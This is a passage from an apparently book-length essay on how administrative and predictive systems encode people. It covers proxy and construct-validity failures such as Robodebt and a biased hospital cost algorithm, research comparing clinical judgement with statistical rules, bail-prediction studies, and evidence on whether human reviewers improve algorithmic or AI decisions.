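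This is sound advice, but it requires an institution to admit that its evidence is weak, and the design of a system can make weak evidence look strong. Under Robodebt, a person who did not answer acquired a debt. Some people did not answer because they could no longer find old payslips or did not understand the letter. An official who counted unchallenged debts as correct would have found the method very accurate. A fair, direct test would have been to obtain the payslips for a random sample of cases, which an office can do before it sends any demands.

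Better evidence arrived while the scheme was running. In numerous decisions, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaged income as a basis for claiming a debt. On Parker's view, each decision counted against the hypothesis that the method was adequate. The government kept using the method until November 2019.

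## When categories and proxies misdescribe people

Under Robodebt, officials could have checked a payslip to find out what someone earned in a fortnight. Many encodings of people are meant to measure something that no document records, such as how ill a patient is overall, how well a teacher teaches, or how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Social researchers argue that this makes people harder to encode than bridges. Engineers may dispute how much weight a bridge can carry, but they agree on what weight is, and the bridge stays the same whatever rating they give it. People disagree about what good teaching is, however. A teacher can also lose her job over a low score, and teachers who know how the score works may change how they teach.

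### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists call teacher effectiveness a "construct", meaning something people can't observe directly and must infer from what they can. Many American school districts infer it from changes in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. Developers overlook the mismatch because they reduce the construct to a single number and treat the two as the same thing.

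Jacobs and Wallach recommend first checking that a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results for similar inputs. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. The British benefit Universal Credit had a similar fault. It counted a claimant's wages over one-month periods that began on the date of the claim, so two monthly payments of £1,000, on 30 March and 29 April, could fall in the same period. The system then treated the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and cut the next benefit payment. Its developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income changed.

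A measure can be reliable and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos. Jacobs and Wallach propose seven tests of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Clifford's two scores do not. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. |
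| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with things it should not track? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | A measure of height should predict weight to some extent. |
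| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe about the concept? | People of lower social status tend to have worse health, so a measure of status should show this. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A kitchen counter built to suit a cook's standing height is no use if she is in a wheelchair. |

None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, two risk scores that both rely on arrests will probably agree, and their agreement may be falsely reassuring. The last test is the most debatable, since it seems odd to call a measurement invalid because of what somebody does with it. Ruth's address is accurate even if a violent man gets hold of it. Jacobs and Wallach include consequences because measurements shape how people understand the thing measured. An office has to consider these consequences before using the measurement,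 whether or not they belong under "validity". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other systems' output.

### Illness recorded as cost

The best-documented failure of construct validity in software concerns American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of the most widely used tools. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, data that outside researchers rarely obtain together.

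Their main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

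At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

Yet the program predicted costs accurately, as its developers had trained it to do. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. Though all these patients had insurance, poverty can also keep people from care through lack of transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence of mistrust and of doctors'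 prejudices as well.

This fault differs from a missing field in a housing record. The program already had the diagnoses, so the encoding could distinguish a very ill patient from a less ill one. The developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, the study's most quoted figure. The percentages, which are easy to misread, describe the make-up of the group, not the proportion of all Black patients who would get help. The increase shows how far the scores favoured healthier white patients, not what a hospital would achieve by installing a better program.

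In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label, the quantity a program is trained to predict. They trained three new programs in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays that good care might prevent, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The results below are for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

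| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, without using race and with only a modest loss of accuracy in predicting costs. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a trial on past data, and the researchers said only that they hoped to build the improvement into a later version.

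The doctors corrected much less. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement. But it gives no reason to expect that a person with the final say will make up for a bad proxy.

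Later researchers have turned the case into routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a stroke model that used colon cancer screening and sinusitis as predictors, though these mainly show that a patient sees doctors often. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that uses a small sample, here 1,024 patients, to find the least biased label, but it can compare only labels that somebody has thought of and recorded.

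*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which risk factors a program should use in the same hospital problem. Using more factors is not always better when the label is a proxy. Suppose that people who live far from a clinic are as ill as everyone else but go less often. Adding distance to the program would improve its predictions of cost but push these patients down the list for help.

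### Faults outside the program

A hospital could predict illness perfectly and still treat patients unfairly if its doctors ignored the risk scores of patients they disliked. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers rather than of the software they use. They describe five traps that developers can fall into when they ignore the institution.

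- **Framing:** modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. A developer may guarantee that a risk score treats racial groups alike, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score only in some cases.
- **Portability:** reusing a solution where its assumptions do not hold. Generators and light bulbs designed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers shared power and paid for it.
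- **Formalism:** treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. American regulators compare hiring rates between groups using an 80 per cent threshold, but this only begins a legal argument about whether the employer's test was necessary.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new system changes the people around it. A risk score may lead judges to give more weight to preventing crime and less to rehabilitation, which has no score.
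- **Solutionism:** assuming that the answer must be technology. A court might bring more defendants to their hearings by paying their bus fares than by predicting who will stay away.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers include at least one social element, such as the judge's likely response, in their models. They admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so their remedy is a better abstraction, and a model of the judge will still leave things out. The traps are most useful as prompts for what to look for, since the paper does not measure how often developers fall into them.

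Valença and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Justiça Algorítmica*, go further and object to treating justice as a property of software at all. They note that in 2024 Uber's app suggested routes through neighbourhoods in Rio de Janeiro that drug traffickers controlled. Comparing the app's decisions across social groups would not have revealed this danger, but an engineer could have found it without any theory of justice, by questioning the domain assumption that a fast route is a safe one. This reply is harder to make about Genderize, another of their examples, which guesses a person's gender from a first name. It has only two categories, so making it equally accurate for men and women does not help people who are neither.

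### Classifications that change what they describe

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how such categories affect people's lives. One of their cases was apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned everyone to a racial group. The group determined where people could live and whom they could marry, so an official could break up a family by reclassifying one member. Bowker and Star used "torque" for the strain on people whose lives do not fit their assigned category. They also argued that a classification becomes hard to notice once forms, offices and routines depend on it.

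Institutions can also change an activity until it fits the form. In *Surveillance and capture*, the computer scientist Philip Agre contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. In the familiar one, which draws on secret police, a watcher observes an activity without changing it. In the other, which he called capture, an organization rearranges the activity so that a computer can track it as it happens. Agre (2001) later presented capture as a reconstruction of how systems analysts have traditionally worked.

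Suppose the housing office gives its outreach workers a phone app. After each conversation with a rough sleeper, the worker must choose "advice given", "referred" or "offer refused". One worker used to sit with Tom for ten minutes and talk about football, which over some weeks might have persuaded him to try a hostel. The app has no code for this, so she starts to open with an offer she knows he will refuse. The record is now accurate because she has changed her work to match it, so an auditor who compared the two would find no fault. Capture can also improve work, as when a ward divides the handover between shifts into fixed steps and nurses stop forgetting patients' allergies.

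People change their behaviour even more when rewards depend on the record. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. In an invented school example, a pupil's score is what she has learned plus what she gains from drilling for the test. Two teachers, Ana and Ben, each add 5 points by drilling. Ana's pupils score 60 + 5 = 65 and Ben's score 50 + 5 = 55, so the scores rank the teachers correctly. The district then ties teachers' jobs to scores, and Ben replaces some of his lessons with drill. His pupils now score 45 + 25 = 70, so he ranks above Ana although his pupils have learned less than before. Jacobs and Wallach report that real schools responded to such scores by manipulating them and encouraging teachers to teach to the test.

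Because of Goodhart's law, fixing a proxy once may not be enough. Recorded chronic conditions were a better guide to need than cost was, but at the time nobody gained from recording them for this purpose. A hospital that received more money for sicker patients would have a reason to record more conditions.

Predictions can change what they predict even when nobody games them. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave a mathematical account of this, which they called performative prediction. A model is stable if no other settings would give a lower average error on the cases that arise when people use that model. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the cases respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical form.

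A model's predictions can be stable and match its data but still be badly wrong about the world. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes police who pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime and so record more crime there. Suppose that two districts have 100 crimes each a year, and that police record 5 of a district's crimes for every tenth of the patrols they send there. They start with 60 per cent of patrols in the first district and 40 per cent in the second, and record 30 crimes and 20. A program trained on these records predicts that the first district will have 60 per cent of recorded crime. The police divide their patrols accordingly, and the prediction comes true every year. If they had started with 80 per cent of patrols in the first district, the program would have predicted 80 per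 cent, and that would have come true too. Checking the predictions against police records would never show that the two districts have equal crime, but a survey of victims might.

The effect can also be welcome. If an office predicts which tenants will lose their homes and then helps them, many of its predictions should turn out false.

### What better measurement can repair

Defenders of formal methods can point out that researchers found many of these faults by measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias by sorting patients into racial categories, which the hospital had recorded from patients' own reports. The program did not use race, but if the hospital had also left race out of its records, it would have hidden the problem.

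In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued that computing can help diagnose social problems, and that writing a program can give people a chance to debate what an institution is trying to do, because a program needs explicit inputs and goals. In an unintended example from the 1980s, described by Zuiderveen Borgesius, a British medical school developed a program to sort applications by imitating its past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, probably because the human selectors had been doing so for years. Such discrimination can be easier to detect in a program than in a selector, who can give a different reason for each rejection, because an investigator can run the program on two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

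This advantage depends on access to the program and its data. Most large commercial programs are proprietary, and few researchers get the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had, so a secret formula may be as hard to challenge as a selector's private opinion.

Better measurement can fix a fault when people agree on what they want to know and can get a better indicator of it. This was true of the Universal Credit fault and much of the hospital case. Other measurement errors can't be fixed. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. People can agree that arrests are an imperfect record of crime, but courts have no record of who committed unsolved crimes.

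The best-known dispute about COMPAS would remain even if the data were perfect. Journalists found that it wrongly gave high scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both. These statements can both be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group might reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a program gives high scores to 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of those with high scores do reoffend. In the first group, it gives high scores to 300 people who will reoffend and 200 who will not, so it is wrong about 40 per cent of the 500 who will not. In the second, it gives high scores to 120 who will reoffend and 80 who will not, so it is wrong about only 10 per cent of the 800 who will not.

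In general, let p be the proportion of a group who will reoffend, t the share of them whom the program flags, and v the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

If p differs between two groups while t and v are the same, the rate of wrongful flags must differ too, unless the program flags nobody or never flags anyone wrongly. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides hold different ideas of fairness and that their dispute is about values. They object to conducting the dispute in mathematics because that makes it harder for the defendants it most affects to take part. The mathematics is still useful because it shows that a court cannot promise both kinds of fairness at once.

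The hospital case also involves both measurement and values. If two managers both want to help the sickest patients, they can learn from evidence that diagnoses are a better guide than cost. If one of them mainly wants to prevent expensive emergencies, avoidable cost may suit her purpose better, and the group she selects will be 21.0 per cent Black instead of 26.7 per cent. They cannot settle which aim to adopt by collecting more data about the patients. They could also disagree about whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. That is a factual question, but the study assumed an answer without testing it.

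Raman and colleagues distinguish ungrounded abstraction, which loses details that matter, from grounded abstraction, in which designers deliberately choose what to keep and drop with the context in mind. The distinction applies to both kinds of fault. The two terms are not exact opposites, because "grounded" describes how designers work and "ungrounded" describes the result. The health industry deliberately chose cost as a proxy, for example, and the choice still put Black patients at a disadvantage. The three researchers developed the distinction by reflecting on their own experience as students, so it is an untested proposal.

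Their account of the data science course does show how deliberation can fail to affect a decision. The assignment had students discuss the people whose records they were about to delete. They then had to delete the records anyway, because the program marking their work accepted nothing else.

When people dispute a category, deliberation has to include the power to change the rule. With better records, the housing office could know exactly how many nights Aisha spends in her flat and how many in her father's house, but the records would not settle whether a woman who cares for her father four nights a week should lose part of the help she gets with her own rent.

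## Whether people judge better than formal rules

The office could let a clerk decide Aisha's case instead of the program, but the clerk would be working from a partial model too. She sees a few papers, talks to Aisha for ten minutes, and has her own idea of what people who look after their parents are usually like, which differs from that of the clerk at the next desk. So the fact that a formal rule leaves things out isn't evidence that a person would decide better. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested this by having people and rules predict the same outcomes and counting each side's mistakes.

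### Equations against experts

The earliest comparison of human and formal prediction known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, used 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were in his favour. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions, and Pollock reproduces the results for two of them in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Their predictions of success on parole were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's count. Their predictions of failure were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists had also left out the cases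 they found doubtful, while the count covered everyone.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected the available studies comparing "clinical" prediction, in which a person combines the evidence in his head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines it. He found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, and in all but one the procedure did about as well as the people or better. Meehl was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

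One study that Meehl discussed in 1954 followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers, plus several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For the men, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual grades and the clerk's had 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. For the women, the figures were 0.69 and 0.70. Meehl saw no significant difference in 1954, though Grove and Meehl later called the gap for the men significant. In both groups, the counsellors' extra information did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

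The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), analysed studies of health and human behaviour and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than people on average. Grove and Meehl, who summarised the results in advance, reported 617 comparisons from 136 studies. They counted a difference only if it was at least as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent of predictions correct. By that standard, the rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. Neither experience nor professional training made much difference to how accurate people were compared with the rules.

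People and the rule tied in nearly half the studies, so the rule's advantage was not overwhelming. Grove and Meehl award the ties to the rule because it is usually cheaper. Meehl had estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as a clerk with a formula. But in most of the studies the people had all the rule's information and more, and the rule never had more than they did. If people reliably noticed relevant facts outside the encoding, they had the chance to show it in these studies.

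The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making important judgements should often ignore most of the evidence and use a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve". Many practitioners object that statistics describe groups, whereas they deal with a unique person. Grove and Meehl counter with the example of a doctor who recommends an operation but refuses, on those grounds, to say how often it works or how often patients die of it. They concede, however, that a patient belongs to many groups with different recovery rates, and that choosing which rate to use is a real difficulty.

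Meehl also considered a complaint close to Weizenbaum's, that using an equation treats a person as a thing. In a 1986 paper that Pollock summarises, he replied that it is not kind to forecast something important about a prisoner or a patient by a less accurate method, at ten times the cost, because it feels warmer. This is a strong reply if accuracy is what the person needs, but it does not settle whether people have a right to a human decision.

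### Why crude rules do well

The rules in these studies were often very simple, which makes their success puzzling. The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered an explanation in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model "proper" if a statistician had chosen the weights to best fit known outcomes, and "improper" if the weights came from anywhere else, such as intuition or a table of random numbers. He found that even improper models usually matched or beat the experts.

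He and Bernard Corrigan had compared five sets of predictions. For each set they built a model that imitated how the judges weighted the facts. They also built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
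|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, by judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of shapes in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

A model of a judge is more accurate than the judge because it applies her policy the same way every time, while she is swayed by whatever else is on her mind. But models with random weights did about as well as models with the judges' own weights, so the judges' sense of how much each fact mattered had added little. The judges did know which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

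Adding up several weak clues helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose that there are M facts, on a common scale, and that r₁, r₂ and so on are their correlations with the outcome. If c is the average correlation between the facts themselves, the correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)c)

If ten facts each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, a score that adds them with equal weights has a correlation of 3 / √28, or about 0.57, with the outcome. Getting the weights exactly right adds little. Even with two unrelated facts, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.8 with one that counts the second double.

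Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before they improve on equal weights. This explains why, in the table, fitted weights did better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 facts, but equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had 90 students and 10 facts.

The method works only if a higher value for each fact always points toward the same outcome, whatever the other facts are. Someone has to choose and record facts that meet this condition, and Dawes thought people were good at doing so. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. A hospital using the formula would still have needed doctors to examine the biopsies.

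Some of the individual comparisons are weak. The Oregon admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 rests on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The committee had admitted all 23, so nobody knows how the applicants it rejected would have done, and an assessor who has already removed the worst candidates will look less perceptive when judged only on the rest. One dean objected that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was little better than a committee with 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16 per cent of the variation, compared with the committee's 4, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84 per cent was predictable.

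### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examine "noise", their term for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. At one insurance company, they asked several underwriters to set premiums for the same files. Executives expected any two underwriters' premiums to differ by around 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. The book also describes a study from the early 1980s in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges were unanimous on whether to send the offender to prison in only three cases.

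Noise matters even if it averages out. If errors are squared before averaging, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that a claimant should get £100 a week, and that half the clerks would award £90 and half £110. They have no bias, but their average squared error is 100. A rule that always awards £95 is biased against every such claimant, and its average squared error is only 25.

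This is the best argument against preferring a clerk merely because she is human. However, the formula ignores who bears the error. A claimant's result depends partly on which clerk decides the case, and may improve on appeal, whereas anyone whose circumstances the rule misdescribes loses every week. Noise audits also give all participants the same written file. If two housing clerks reach different decisions about Tom because one of them rang the shelter, that difference is not noise, because they had different information.

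### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the classic example of a fact that should overturn a rule. A sociologist has an equation that gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The sociologist should now abandon the equation's prediction for the professor, who is a misfit in the terms used here. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the data, so a sensible equation would not have included them.

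Few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. A doctor can establish a fracture almost beyond doubt, and everyone knows that it keeps people from going out for the evening. Meehl thought that the exceptions clinicians saw were mostly inferences, such as a belief about a patient's hidden motives, which might be wrong and might not affect the outcome even if it were right. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so overrule more correct predictions than wrong ones.

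In the earlier example of 1,000 applications with identical records, a rule that grants them all makes 60 errors. Suppose a clerk reviews them and refuses any applicant who seems evasive. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 people who should be refused seem evasive, but so do 94 of the other 940, because people get nervous in offices. She catches 40 errors and creates 94, so the total rises from 60 to 114. Evasiveness is a real clue, nearly seven times as common among the people she should refuse, but acting on it makes her decisions less accurate than the rule's.

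If both kinds of error are equally bad, an override helps only when it is more likely than not to be right. For a rule with an error rate of e, the clue must be more than (1 − e)/e times as common among the cases the rule gets wrong as among those it gets right. Here the threshold is 940/60, or about 16. Phone calls that expose 40 false tenancies and wrongly cast doubt on 2 real ones easily meet it and reduce the errors to 22. The more accurate the rule, the stronger the evidence a reviewer needs to overrule it. If the rule is right 99 per cent of the time, the clue must be more than 99 times as common.

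Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. To his knowledge, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better than the formula. The staff may have been right about the errors they noticed, but it would have been more sensible to correct those and otherwise keep the formula, since dropping it brought back all the less obvious errors it had prevented.

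Grove and Meehl are less convincing about the eight studies in which people predicted better than the rule. They attribute these results partly to chance and partly to people having extra information. But the dispute is about whether extra information can help, and by explaining the results this way they concede that it sometimes does. They also left out studies in which people, but not the rule, could decline to predict the hard cases. This was fair to both sides, but as a result their review provides little evidence about a person who leaves most cases to the rule and steps in for a few.

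### Judges and bail

American bail hearings come closer to that situation. A judge sees the defendant in person as well as reading the file, and decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, and asked what would have happened if the program had made the decisions.

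But nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, because the judge's decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and a judge jails the 20 who seem confused in court. Of the 80 she releases, 8 fail to return. A program trained on the released defendants estimates a risk of 10 per cent and recommends releasing all 100. But if 12 of the 20 jailed defendants would also have failed to return, the true risk is 20 per cent. In that case, the defendants' confusion was a sign of risk that the judge noticed and the data don't show.

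Kleinberg and colleagues avoided guessing at unseen outcomes by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is on record, so the program can pick 10 of them to jail, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. This method can only test the program on making lenient decisions stricter.

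The program did better than the judges. In a wider simulation, which required some assumptions about jailed defendants, it could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program rated most dangerous, and more than half of those released did not return. The researchers also built a model of the judges' own decisions, and it outperformed the judges, as Dawes would have expected. On average, the judges were misled by whatever they were picking up in the courtroom. These are estimates from past cases, and no court has shown that adopting the program would produce the same gains.

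Some judges may spot relevant facts that an algorithm misses, even if the average judge does not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied an American bail system in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. It also used differences between judges to estimate the outcomes that nobody had observed. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked which cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

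The successful judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to react less strongly to conspicuous events. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It fits the arithmetic above, because a few judges with good clues can beat a rule even when judges who merely have more clues cannot. A court could track whether each judge's overrides improve decisions and allow them only from judges whose overrides have helped, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

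### A person to check the machine

Governments often promise that a person will review a program's decisions. This review is useful only if the reviewer can tell the program's mistakes from its successes. Reviewers may instead overrule the program too often, as most of the bail judges did, or simply agree with it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes automation bias as the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. He adds that some people follow the advice to reduce their own responsibility, and that reviewers often lack the "time, context or skills" to do more than rubber-stamp decisions.

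The hospital program used cost as a measure of illness, and the doctors who could have corrected it barely changed which patients it selected. Pollock quotes Meehl's summary of a much older study, in which fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. When the counsellors knew what an equation had predicted, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate than the equation's, though the difference was only borderline significant. Counsellors who were poor at forecasting caught up with the good ones when they used the equation.

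*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies and finds that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that, on the evidence, people mostly cannot. The promise of oversight also helped agencies adopt doubtful systems and gave the agencies and their suppliers someone else to blame. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should show that it is suitable and that the planned form of oversight works, and should submit both claims for public approval. His argument implies that the presence of a human reviewer is no reason to approve a bad system, though removing the reviewer would not necessarily make the system safer.

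*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools experiments from 106 studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better.

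Medical studies since then have used much stronger systems, and several have found the same pattern. In a trial of 92 doctors published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2025, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment decisions than those who could not, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from a language model and planted errors in some of it. Doctors who received the faulty advice scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those whose advice was sound. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output.

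Both of those trials used written cases, so the doctors and the model had the same information. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. The better results come from real clinics where people and software did different jobs. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the rest, whereas normally two would read them all. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0. In follow-up results from 2026, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between screenings with the program and 1.76 without it. This showed that the new arrangement was no worse, but not that it was better.

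Software can also check a person's work. In a German screening study that Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, a program raised an alarm if a radiologist judged a scan normal but the program had rated it highly suspicious. These alarms led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the program had labelled normal. In the same year, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI tested a system that ran in the background and warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

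The arrangement may produce these results because a clinician who gets a warning has already formed a view of the patient to compare it with, whereas a reviewer who sees the program's answer first may never form one. That advantage may not last. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the program's mistakes has to consider how they will stay in practice.

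### What European law requires

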